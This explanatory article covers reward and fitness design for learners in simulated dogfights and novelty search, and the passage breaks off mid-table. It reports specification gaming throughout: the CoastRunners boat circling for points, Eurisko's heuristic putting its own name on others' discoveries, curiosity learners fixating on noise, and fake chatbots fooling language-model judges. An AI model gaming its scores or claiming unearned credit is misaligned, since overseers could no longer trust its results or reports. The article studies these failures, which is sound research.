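# Reward design for learners that search for new manoeuvres in simulated combat: how a score can pay for the wrong behaviour

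## Scores, learners and simulated dogfights

In simulated air combat, computer programs fly virtual aircraft against each other or against a human pilot. Air forces use it to train pilots, plan missions and develop tactics. Engineers traditionally wrote rules for the computer-flown aircraft by hand, based on what experienced pilots know. More recently, many have turned to machine learning, in which a program improves its flying over many simulated fights. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) reviewed 24 groups of such studies in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. They include tactics development among the uses, because a learner with few restrictions can explore strategies that nobody has written down.

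Training adjusts the learner to raise a single number, the score. The designers choose the score to represent the behaviour they want, called the intended objective. Because the score only approximates that objective, training can raise the score without producing the intended behaviour.

### How a learner raises a score

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in small time steps. At each step it receives a description of the situation, chooses an action, and gets back a new situation and a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. In most air combat studies the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. Over a very large number of steps, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The learner must also try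 new actions, because it cannot find a better one by always repeating the best so far. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a human expert typically provides the reward feedback.

Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, such as one fight. Most systems also discount rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

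Suppose one policy earns 1 point on each of three steps, while another earns nothing on the first two steps and 4 points on the third. Without discounting, their returns are 3 and 4, so the second policy is better. At a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 2.71 and 3.24, and the second is still better. At 0.5, they are 1.75 and 1, so training now favours the policy that collects its points early, although only the discount factor in the score has changed.

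*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the number of steps that matter is roughly 1 divided by (1 minus the discount factor). In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) used a factor of 0.99, which gives about 100 steps, for an agent that flew in that US military research competition. Their flying policies acted 50 times per simulated second, so 100 steps covered about two seconds of a fight that could last 300. A hit ten seconds away counted for less than 1 per cent of its value. They partly addressed this by adding a higher-level policy that chose only ten times a second, so that 100 steps covered ten seconds.

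Evolutionary search instead keeps a population of policies, lets each one fly, and gives each a single score from a fitness function, the counterpart of the reward. Policies with high fitness become parents. The algorithm combines their parameters, adds small random changes and tests the offspring in the same way, repeating the process over many generations. Because the fitness function scores the whole flight, the algorithm needs no reward for individual moments.

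### What counts as specification gaming

Both methods can produce behaviour that scores well but is useless. This is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which has done what it was built to do. In their definition, the specification includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main scoring formula.

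The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which described a reinforcement learner that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points only for hitting targets beside the course, not for progress along it, although most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The researchers had assumed that points would reflect racing. The learner found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

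The scores alone would have made that experiment look like a success, so a workable definition of specification gaming must also consider intent. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define it as an action that scores highly but that the developers or users did not intend. By this definition, they found gaming in every leading language model they examined, in most of their eight task settings, so the problem persists a decade after the boat race. It also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, has a category for cases in which evolution satisfied a fitness function as written but not as intended.

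Skalse and colleagues formalised this problem in 2022. They call a stand-in score hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. Circling the lagoon and finishing the race are such a pair. The condition is easy to meet, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a score is hackable is not enough to tell whether the policy that training actually produces will be good or bad.

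Three other kinds of trouble look similar from a distance.

When a learner simply fails to learn, its score stays low. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained four standard algorithms on the same combat score, and one of them, A2C, made little progress. It did not behave as they wanted, but it had not found a way to score highly by behaving wrongly.

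An ordinary software fault that lowers the score is not gaming, since training tends to steer away from it. A bug allows gaming when a learner can use it repeatedly to gain points. Pope and colleagues found a fault that could help or hurt a learner. The same network gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors, and over many decisions the differences grew until they changed the winner of some fights. The team fixed this by cutting off the surplus decimals. This fault was not gaming either, because no training run had selected it for its benefits.

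The hardest case to distinguish from a faulty score is a learner that picks up the wrong goal under a correct one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following skilfully while its score fell further below zero. (When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability rather than a wrong goal.) The scoring formula was sound and the low score reflected the failure, whereas in the boat race the wrong behaviour scored well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect,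 and goal misgeneralization, where it can be merely incomplete, so that several goals fit the training data and lead to different behaviour only in new situations.

### The geometry of a simulated dogfight

A dogfight is a close-range fight within sight of the opponent, in which each pilot traditionally tries to get behind the other. Pope and colleagues describe a version that makes a good example because its rules are short and public. One simulated F-16 fighter fights another. The open-source flight model JSBSim calculates how each aircraft moves and rotates in response to its controls. The learner sets four of these controls: the ailerons, which roll the aircraft; the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down; the rudder, which swings the nose sideways; and the throttle. The simulator supplies the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health without sensor noise.

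Two angles describe who is threatening whom. The track angle is the angle between an aircraft's nose and its opponent, and is zero when the aircraft points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle is the angle between the opponent's tail and one's own aircraft. It is zero directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees directly in front. These two angles also determine the opponent's angles. For example, the opponent's track angle is 180 degrees minus one's own adverse angle.

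| Geometry | Own track angle | Own adverse angle | Whose gun bears, if in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase, own aircraft behind | 0° | 0° | Own only |
| Tail chase, own aircraft in front | 180° | 180° | Opponent's only |
| Head-on pass | 0° | 180° | Both |
| Flying directly apart | 180° | 0° | Neither |

Range is the distance between the two aircraft, and closure rate is the speed at which that distance shrinks. In a tail chase both aircraft fly the same way, so the closure rate is only the difference between their speeds. An attacker who matches the opponent's speed can stay behind and keep firing. In a head-on pass the speeds add. If each aircraft flies at 750 feet per second, they close 2,500 feet in under two seconds, and each is exposed to the other's gun throughout.

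The simulated gun does damage without firing bullets. An aircraft loses health for as long as it is inside its opponent's weapons engagement zone, a cone 2 degrees wide that runs from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the opponent's nose. Damage per second is (3,000 minus the range in feet) divided by 2,500, which comes to 1 at the near edge, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and nothing at the far edge. A hard deck at 1,000 feet, the minimum altitude, stands in for the ground. An aircraft wins when its opponent's health reaches zero, either through gun damage or because the opponent has dropped through the hard deck. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds is a draw.

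### Why combat needs a stand-in score

A beginner almost never wins by shooting, so a score based on winning alone, which would seem the natural choice, gives it almost nothing to learn from. At 3,000 feet the cone is only about 105 feet across. An aircraft pointed in a random direction would have the centre of its opponent inside the cone about once in 13,000 tries, and the range would also have to be right. Pope and colleagues warn that such a learner may never receive a reward, and so never learn the task.

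The true result also comes late. DeMay, White and colleagues, who built the competition's simulator at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describe two common remedies in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). Designers can use curriculum learning, which starts the learner on easier tasks and works up to the real one. Or they can add shaping rewards, which are extra points for intermediate steps such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues caution that shaping is prone to encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game.

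Stand-in scores are needed mainly for practical reasons. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) cites earlier work that trained long-range combat policies on kill results alone, but holds that using only the final result often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. Its own score combines the result with points for position and for avoiding threats.

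Designers who want to reward good flying during a fight have to define it in numbers, and no agreed formula exists. The search for one began before learned pilots existed. In *Heuristic Approach to the Development of Ratings and Tactics*, a July 1977 study for NASA, Hague wanted a number to compare the manoeuvring ability of two aircraft regardless of their weapons. His simplest rating was the percentage of the fight during which an aircraft kept its opponent within 30 degrees of its nose. An aircraft that did this for 12 seconds of a 40-second fight would score 30, and the higher score won. He chose 30 degrees over 10 because the wider cone made the result less sensitive to small changes.

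In Hague's sample fight, both aircraft steered straight for each other as hard as they could, which led to a series of crossing passes. Every firing opportunity came at high closing speed and at a large angle from the opponent's tail, and neither aircraft got behind the other. The 30-degree rating gives a moment in such a pass the same credit as a moment spent steadily behind the opponent. A second version, then in use for studies at NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore counted only the time when the aircraft was also within 30 degrees of the opponent's tail. Neither version accounts for the distance between the aircraft.

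Hague also listed other candidates: a narrower cone, a weighted mix of cones, extra weight for the first firing opportunity, and estimated kill probabilities for the actual weapons, although reliable data for these were often missing at the design stage. The argument for each depended on judgement about what matters in a fight. His ratings were safer than a modern score in one respect, because no program was searching for ways to raise them. Computer time was too expensive for that, and he worked out better tactics by trial and error.

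Designers still disagree half a century later. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a system for missile combat between teams, the term for tactical advantage is largest when an aircraft points its nose at a nearby enemy. Dantas and colleagues, who also study team missile combat, subtract the enemy's pointing advantage from the aircraft's own. A close head-on encounter therefore earns nearly the maximum from the first formula and zero from the second. Both choices are defensible, but they would teach a learner different things about flying nose to nose.

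### Three gaps between a high score and a good manoeuvre

A manoeuvre that scores highly in training can still be worthless. The source of the failure matters, because a better scoring formula will not fix a faulty flight model.

**Score and intention.** The scoring formula may reward something other than what the designers want, as the points in CoastRunners did. A perfect simulator would not fix this, because the behaviour would be just as unwanted in the real world.

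A simulator exploit is a manoeuvre that works only because the simulation differs from what it represents. Every simulator simplifies. In Dantas and colleagues' simulator, for example, aircraft fight at constant altitude, and in Pope and colleagues' simulator they do damage without firing a shot. Most simplifications are harmless until a learner depends on one. Flight tests can expose differences between the simulation and real flight. Gorton and colleagues report that developers in a later US programme flew an agent on a modified F-16 in multiple sorties against simulated adversaries. Dantas and colleagues say their own work has been entirely in simulation.

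A manoeuvre may succeed only because the opponent in training had a particular weakness. Even if the score is right and the physics accurate, the manoeuvre will then fail against a pilot who responds differently. DeMay and colleagues consider a diverse set of adversaries necessary to prevent this kind of overfitting. Pope and colleagues used thirty different opponents in addition to self-play, in which a learner trains against current or earlier copies of itself, and still found that the performance of their individual flying policies depended on the opponent. Dantas and colleagues name the same risk in their own results, because the enemy aircraft in their simulation follow fixed rules and never adapt.

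## Learners rewarded for finding something new

Engineers run some learners only to produce new behaviour for people to examine. Such a learner never has to control a real aircraft, so one excellent manoeuvre among many bad ones can justify a whole run. *Learning Novel Fighter Combat Maneuver Rules via Genetic Algorithms* (Smith and Dike, 1995) describes an early example, a program that evolved manoeuvre rules for a simulated X-31, an experimental jet fighter, in one-on-one fights against a conventional opponent.

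The X-31 suited a search for new tactics because it could fly in conditions that other fighters had to avoid. Pilots had very little doctrine for fighting in those conditions, though they had decades of it for ordinary dogfights. A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Increasing the angle adds lift up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls, lift falls, and most aircraft spin or tumble. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Experimental Fighter Can Turn on a Dime, Pentagon Says*, the X-31 manoeuvred at 70 degrees, while other advanced American fighters commonly did not exceed 20 to 45. Defense Media Network attributes its control at such angles to three paddle-like vanes that redirected the engine's exhaust. An X-31 pilot could therefore swing the nose towards an opponent without waiting for the flight path to follow.

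### How the fighter system evolved its rules

The program was a learning classifier system, which stores its policy as a list of if-then rules and improves the list with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm's population was the rule list of one aircraft, so each member was a single rule rather than a whole policy.

Every rule had a condition and an action. The system encoded the state of the fight as a string of binary digits, using a few digits for each quantity, such as the angles between the aircraft, the range, the speed and the altitude. A condition was a string of the same length made up of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. A simplified code might use two digits for range and two for track angle, with 00 for the smallest values and 11 for the largest. The condition 00## would then apply at close range whatever the track angle, while 0000 would apply only when the opponent was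 close and almost dead ahead. The action specified a target bank angle, angle of attack and speed, and the simulator worked out how a pilot would try to reach them.

Learning then ran as a loop:

1. The system encodes the current state of the fight.
2. It finds every rule whose condition matches. If there is none, the aircraft flies straight and level.
3. It chooses among the matching rules by their fitness, and the aircraft attempts the chosen rule's action.
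4. The simulator moves both aircraft forward, and steps 1 to 3 repeat until the engagement ends.
5. The system scores the whole engagement and gives that score to every rule that acted in it.
6. The genetic algorithm replaces some of the rules, and a new engagement begins.

The score in step 5 measured position by average angular advantage, which is the opponent's track angle minus one's own, averaged over the fight. The team chose this over outcomes they had considered, such as the ratio of kills to losses and the time to the first kill. They added a bonus for having the opponent within 5 degrees of the nose, to encourage chances to fire the gun.

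The angular advantage is 180 degrees when an aircraft is directly behind its opponent and minus 180 when the opponent is directly behind it. It is zero when the two meet head-on or fly directly apart. An X-31 that spends 10 seconds of a 30-second fight head-on and 20 seconds directly behind its opponent averages (10 × 0 + 20 × 180) ÷ 30, or 120 degrees. The bonus depends only on where the aircraft's own nose points, so the aircraft also earns it in a head-on pass.

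Step 5 also assigns credit crudely. Traditional classifier systems pass credit backwards from each rule to the one that acted before it, so a rule that sets up a later success eventually receives some. These chains are long and often unreliable. The fighter system instead gave the full score to every rule that had acted. A rule that acted once in a winning fight and made no difference received as much credit as the rule that produced the win. Selection could remove such a rule only if it also acted in fights that went badly.

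The genetic algorithm combined two parent rules by cutting both strings at the same point and swapping the ends. If the parents are 00##11 and 1100#0 and the cut falls in the middle, the offspring are 00#0#0 and 110#11. New rules needed a fitness value before they had acted, so each inherited the average of its parents' values.

This inheritance left a loophole, because a new rule could combine pieces of two successful parents into a condition that never matched any situation. Since the rule never acted, no bad result lowered its inherited fitness, and it kept producing offspring. The team called such rules parasites and reduced the fitness of rules that did not act. Parasites are a small case of specification gaming inside the learner. Fitness was meant to represent usefulness in a fight, but a rule could keep a high fitness without ever acting.

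Smith and Dike report that the resulting manoeuvres let the X-31 exploit its abilities beyond the stall against the conventional fighter. The team wanted novel tactics above all, but no term in the score measured novelty. The novelty came from giving an unusual aircraft few restrictions, and people decided afterwards which results were new.

### The pilots' objection and two-sided learning

*Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) reports that fighter test pilots evaluated the results favourably but considered the opponent's static strategy a limitation. Such an opponent makes overfitting more likely, and no score computed under the same test conditions could have revealed this fault.

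The team responded with two-sided learning, in which both aircraft run a classifier system and both adapt. There was good reason to expect this to help. Pagie and Mitchell compared ordinary evolution with coevolution, in which the training cases evolve alongside the strategies that must solve them. Coevolution produced high-quality strategies in 86 of 100 runs, and ordinary evolution in 2 of 100. But their task was a classification problem with known right answers, so they could measure a strategy's quality independently of the contest. A dogfight has no known right answers to check against, and an aircraft's score depends on which opponent it meets.

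According to Smith and colleagues, both aircraft developed interesting strategies, but the red queen effect made the results hard to evaluate. In a two-sided experiment, each learner is scored against an opponent that is also learning, so the score no longer measures how much the learner has improved. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973 to describe species that must keep evolving to hold their own against one another.

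Suppose that the X-31 and its opponent adapt for three generations, and that the current X-31 wins half its fights against the current opponent in each one. The training score is 50 per cent throughout. To find out what happened, the experimenters can take the latest X-31 and replay it against saved copies of earlier opponents. Three very different histories are consistent with the same flat score:

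| What both sides did | Wins against generation 1 | Wins against generation 2 | Wins against generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved steadily | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Stayed the same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Went round in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors | 10% | 90% | 50% |

A circular history, in which old tactics return as if they were new, is the most difficult kind for a learner rewarded for discovery. Each generation's change of tactics seems to counter the previous one, but the latest tactic loses badly to the first, which reappears a few generations later. A score can even fall while a learner improves, if its opponent improves faster.

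In 1997 Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi, who studied the problem in competing robots, proposed a "master tournament", in which the best individual of every generation meets the best opponent of every generation. For 100 generations, this takes 10,000 pairings. The results distinguish steady progress from circling, but they compare the two lineages only with each other. If both drift towards a style of fighting that no outside pilot would use, each can become steadily better at beating that style, and the tournament will record progress.

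### Is it easier to look for novelty than to control an aircraft?

Researchers had often struggled to make classifier systems solve simple test problems, yet this fairly primitive one kept producing results in a complicated setting. The team gave three reasons for its success. The first two were the way the system assigned credit and the way it encoded actions. The third, which they considered possibly the most important, was that they had asked only for innovative tactics and not for online control, in which the learner must fly the aircraft while it is still learning.

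Simple arithmetic supports this claim. Suppose that each training run has a one in twenty chance of yielding an excellent manoeuvre and otherwise yields nothing. Such a learner would be useless as a controller. As a source of ideas, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in twenty runs and a 95 per cent chance in sixty, and the failures use up only computer time. The rules also need not cover every situation, as a controller's must. A manoeuvre that starts from one particular position is worth having even if the same rules would fly badly from any other.

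People also review the output before anyone uses it. Condition-action rules make this easier, because an engineer can look up which rule acted at each moment and what it called for. A reviewer can discard a manoeuvre that turns out to depend on an error in the simulator. The title of a later chapter on the project, *Discovering Novel Fighter Combat Maneuvers: simulating test pilot creativity* (2002), fits this division of labour, since test pilots also try out unusual ideas and others decide which ones belong in the manual.

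But the argument depends on reviewers recognising a bad result, which is harder when the learner is searching for unfamiliar manoeuvres. A pilot who has flown a thousand ordinary turns knows how tight they can be, how much speed the aircraft loses and what a faulty turn looks like. Almost nobody had that experience beyond the stall, where the airflow is turbulent and hard to model, making simulator errors more likely. Reviewers could therefore struggle to tell an impossible turn from a brilliant one, because both could look equally strange.

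Reviewers' approvals can be much less reliable when the manoeuvres are unfamiliar. Suppose a learner produces 1,000 high-scoring manoeuvres, of which 50 are genuine, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the genuine ones, or 45. If the manoeuvres are of a familiar kind and the reviewers wrongly accept only 2 per cent of the other 950, they also approve 19 bad ones, and 70 per cent of what they approve is genuine. If the learner and its score stay the same but the manoeuvres are unfamiliar, and the rate of wrong acceptance rises to 20 per cent, they approve 190 bad ones, and only 19 per cent of what they approve is genuine.

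The X-31 project was better placed than most to check its results, because a real X-31 was flying and could in principle settle doubts about the physics. The pilots' objection also shows that reviewers can find faults in an experiment without knowing what the right manoeuvre looks like. The team's results support its claim that seeking novelty made learning easier, but it also made the results harder to check. When nobody can fly the manoeuvres a search produces, checking them may be harder than finding them.

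### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

In the fighter system, people judged novelty after the learner had finished. Other designers have built that judgement into the score. An interest score rates how new, surprising or promising a behaviour is, and the learner searches for behaviour that raises it, as with any other score.

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program of the late 1970s and early 1980s, is an early and much-cited example. It explored subjects such as mathematics, circuit design and games by creating new concepts from old ones. Each concept was a record with named entries, including its worth, a number up to about 1,000. Eurisko worked through a list of tasks from the top, and tasks that involved concepts of high worth moved up the list.

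Eurisko's rules of thumb, or heuristics, were concepts of the same kind. They also had worth values, and other heuristics could inspect and change them. A typical heuristic might be to look at the extreme cases of a concept that had proved useful. When a discovery turned out to be valuable, Eurisko raised the worth of the heuristics listed as its discoverers in proportion to the discovery's worth, and so used them more often.

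Lenat described the weakness of this rule in his 1983 paper on the program. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created rose almost to the maximum worth, and at first he and his colleagues could not see why. They traced its activity and found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had found nothing itself. The fighter system's passengers similarly earned credit by being present when other rules succeeded, but they had to act in the fight to get it.

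The fault was difficult to repair because heuristics could modify Eurisko's own code, including, in principle, any safeguard written in it. Lenat finally made a small part of the program that heuristics could not modify. He also reported a second accident, in which Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics because they were bad, and that heuristic was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

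Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*, where each entrant designed a fleet of warships within a budget of one trillion credits. Lenat gave the program the rules and let it run simulated battles between candidate fleets overnight. Eurisko won in 1981 with 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, while most entrants brought around twenty. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, partly to reward agility. Eurisko won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow the rest. The organisers indicated that they would end the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, and he withdrew.

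Whether those fleets count as specification gaming depends on whose objective one considers. Lenat wanted to win under the published rules, and Eurisko did that. The organisers wanted a contest between fleets that resembled a plausible space navy, but their rules did not require that resemblance. In either case, the fleets' score was better grounded than worth alone, because it depended on whether another player's fleet survived or sank, which a heuristic could not change by claiming credit for a discovery.

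Lenat himself went through the results each morning, removed poor ideas and steered the next night's run. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the victory and Eurisko with 40 per cent. Most of what is known about the program comes from his own accounts, so it is hard to say how much its worth values would have achieved without him.

### Novelty search

Worth combined several qualities into one number, which the program could edit. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a much simpler interest score, novelty search, which they set out fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It ignores performance. An evolutionary algorithm bases each policy's fitness on how far its behaviour is from behaviour the search has already seen.

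The designers first choose a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what a policy did. For a robot in a maze, it can be the place where the robot stopped. The algorithm keeps an archive of earlier behaviours. The novelty of a policy x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k

With k set to 3 and neighbours at distances of 2, 3 and 4 metres, the novelty is the average distance, 3. Once the search has stored several robots that stopped nearby, the distances might fall to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, and the same behaviour would have a novelty of only 0.2. The score therefore steers the population away from places it has already reached.

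Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search, which rewards robots for finishing somewhere new, in a maze with dead ends that led close to the exit. When they used an ordinary fitness function that rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, evolution kept sending them into the dead ends, because the correct route first led away from the exit. It solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40, although it had no information about the exit. Once robots had filled up a dead end, later robots could gain novelty only by stopping elsewhere, and eventually some reached the exit.

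This striking result depended partly on the maze's walls, which limited where the robots could go. The designers had also chosen a description of behaviour in which reaching the exit was one of the few remaining ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley also tried a maze with a gap in its outer wall, which let the robots wander into unlimited empty space where every additional metre counted as new. Novelty search solved that version in only about one run in twenty.

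A learner can earn a high novelty score by varying something that the description of its behaviour measures but nobody cares about. If the description is the aircraft's position at the end of a dogfight, a policy can score well by ignoring its opponent and flying off in a direction that no earlier policy has taken, or by crashing in a new place. If the description is the full history of the track angle, any new pattern of wobbling earns a high score. Limiting the description to a few meaningful quantities reduces the problem, but then the score does not reward a discovery that shows up only in other quantities. Designers no longer have to define a good manoeuvre, but they still have to decide which differences between manoeuvres matter, and that requires much of the same knowledge.

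### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards apply an idea related to novelty search, but at every time step rather than to whole flights, so a reinforcement learner can use them. The learner trains a second network, the predictor, to forecast what it will observe next, and earns a reward when the forecast is wrong. A large error suggests an unfamiliar situation. As the predictor improves, familiar situations no longer bring a reward, and the learner moves on to new ones.

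Deepak Pathak and colleagues published a widely used version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). A network first compresses each observation into a list of features. The reward is then

r = (η ÷ 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η (eta) sets the size of the reward and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. If the predictor expects the features (2, 3), the learner observes (2, 5) and η is 1, the squared distance is 4 and the reward is 2.

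The formula rewards the learner for encountering anything it fails to predict, including things that nobody could predict. The standard example is a television showing random static. Each new picture is unpredictable however long the learner watches, so the prediction error never falls and the learner keeps receiving reward. A learner rewarded only for prediction error therefore has a strong incentive to stop exploring and keep watching the screen.

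Pathak and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They trained the features to help work out which action the learner had taken between two observations, so the features tended to leave out anything that its actions did not affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues showed in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) that this method can fail when the noise depends on the learner's actions. They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the learner an action that changed the channel at random. The television attracted the learner and greatly slowed its progress towards the goal, although some runs still reached it eventually.

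A learner rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck on actions with unpredictable results. Nikolay Savinov and colleagues (2018) trained learners in a first-person maze game and gave them a gadget that marked walls. The learner rewarded for prediction errors kept shooting at the walls, because the exact result of each shot was hard to predict. A learner flying a simulated X-31 could similarly keep earning reward by losing control of the aircraft. An aircraft tumbling beyond the stall moves chaotically, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different orientations a few seconds later.

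In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber identified the problem that rewarding prediction error draws a learner to noise it can never predict, and he proposed rewarding the reduction in error instead. Suppose that the predictor's errors on a learnable manoeuvre fall from 8 to 5 to 3 over successive attempts, while its errors on static stay at 10. A reward equal to the error gives 8, 5 and 3 for the manoeuvre and 10 every time for the static, so the learner favours the static. A reward equal to the reduction in error gives 3 and then 2 for the manoeuvre and nothing for the static.

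Learning progress is harder to measure, because the learner has to compare its errors over time and the comparison is noisy. The learner can also make progress at predicting trivial things, which a large simulated world supplies almost endlessly. A learner flying an aircraft could study how it drifts at 10,000 feet, then at 10,100 and 10,200, and improve its predictions each time without finding a useful tactic.

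Burda and colleagues proposed a different repair, random network distillation, later in 2018. Its predictor has to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly generated network when shown the current observation. The correct output for a given observation never changes, so an unpredictable next step no longer earns a reward by itself, though a screen that produced endless new pictures still could. The method did very well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game known for its scarce rewards. The researchers also noticed that once the learner had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a rolling skull. The learner has rarely survived such encounters, so surviving them still earns a reward for novelty.

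### Language models as judges of interest

A person would recognise at once that the hundredth variation on a theme is boring, but none of these formulas accounts for this. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed getting that judgement from a language model. The training text for such a model includes an enormous amount of writing about things people find interesting, and the researchers hoped that the model's judgements would reflect those people's standards.

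OMNI chooses which task a learner practises next. It first measures learning progress on each task from recent changes in the success rate. It then gives a language model a list of tasks the learner already does well, and the model classifies the other tasks as interesting or boring by comparison. A task classified as boring keeps only a tiny fraction of its weight when the next task is drawn at random.

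Suppose a learner has 15 worthwhile tasks and 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and makes equal learning progress on all of them. Without the filter, it spends 15 ÷ 105, or 14 per cent, of its practice on worthwhile tasks. If the filter cuts each repetitive task to a thousandth of its weight, the share rises to 15 ÷ 15.09, or over 99 per cent. In the researchers' experiments, learners trained with the filter did better than those that followed learning progress alone. The method's successor, *OMNI-EPIC*, by Maxence Faldor and colleagues, appeared at a 2025 conference. It also has the language model write the code for new tasks, and compares each new task with similar ones in an archive before accepting it.

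The filter works well when the boring tasks are obviously boring, but it has no formula that anyone can inspect. The score is the model's answer to a particular question, and a long enough search may find tasks that the model rates highly for the wrong reasons. Experiments in which language models judged other qualities have found large errors of this kind. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a fake chatbot that returned the same text to every question. The text contained nothing useful, but its layout confused the judging model, and the chatbot won 86.5 per cent of comparisons on one popular test after a correction for length. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models which check answers against a reference sometimes accepted a reply that consisted only of a colon or a stock opening phrase.

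Those judges were rating helpfulness and correctness, and people at least roughly agree on those. Ratings of how interesting a manoeuvre is are harder to check. A model might score a manoeuvre highly because its description is confident, or because it resembles famous manoeuvres in the model's training text. The second tendency would be especially damaging in a search for new tactics, since the model would reward the rediscovery of well-known ones.

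Research proposals offer a test of this risk because people can search earlier papers for the same ideas. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents and look actively for copied ideas. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without acknowledgement. Reviewers of air combat usually have no comparable record of earlier work to search.

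A formula written by a language model is easier to inspect than the model's verdict, because people can read the formula and see what it rewards. George Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) took this approach in mathematics, where Lenat had begun. Their language model writes short programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps and recombines the better ones. The best programs beat hand-written measures at leading a search to known ideas in elementary number theory. But the researchers needed known ideas to tell which programs were better, and it remains uncertain whether a measure that leads a search to known mathematics would also help identify something new.

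Even a careful human judgement that an idea is interesting may not hold up once the idea has been tested. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned research proposals, some written by experts and some by a language model. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who saw only the proposals had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones. After the researchers had done the work and written it up, reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, on novelty and excitement as well as effectiveness.

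## How a shaped combat score can favour the wrong manoeuvre

A score for performance usually adds several formulas together, and the sum can favour a manoeuvre that nobody meant to encourage. Such scores still look safer than scores for interest, because they measure things that pilots have valued for decades, such as getting behind an opponent. Pope and colleagues published the complete reward for the AlphaDogfight agent they built at Lockheed Martin, so anyone can calculate the reward it received for a given position.

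The agent's higher-level policy, the selector, switches between three flying policies. The control-zone policy tries to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent cannot take the advantage away. The aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter concentrate on gun attacks. The team trained each policy with its own reward, a sum of terms given at every step.

### What each term pays for

The relative-position term rewards the classic attack from behind:

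r = (θ − 2) × S − θ + 1

Here θ is the track angle divided by 180, and S switches smoothly around an adverse angle of 90 degrees, from close to 0 when the aircraft is behind its opponent to close to 1 when it is in front. Behind the opponent, the formula reduces to 1 − θ, so the aircraft earns most by pointing straight at it. In front, the θ terms cancel and the formula gives −1 wherever the aircraft points.

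Pope and colleagues also used two simpler terms, each a penalty that grows with one of the angles. All three give different values in the four basic positions:

| Geometry | Track-angle term | Adverse-angle term | Relative-position term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase, own aircraft behind | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Tail chase, own aircraft in front | −1 | −1 | −1 |
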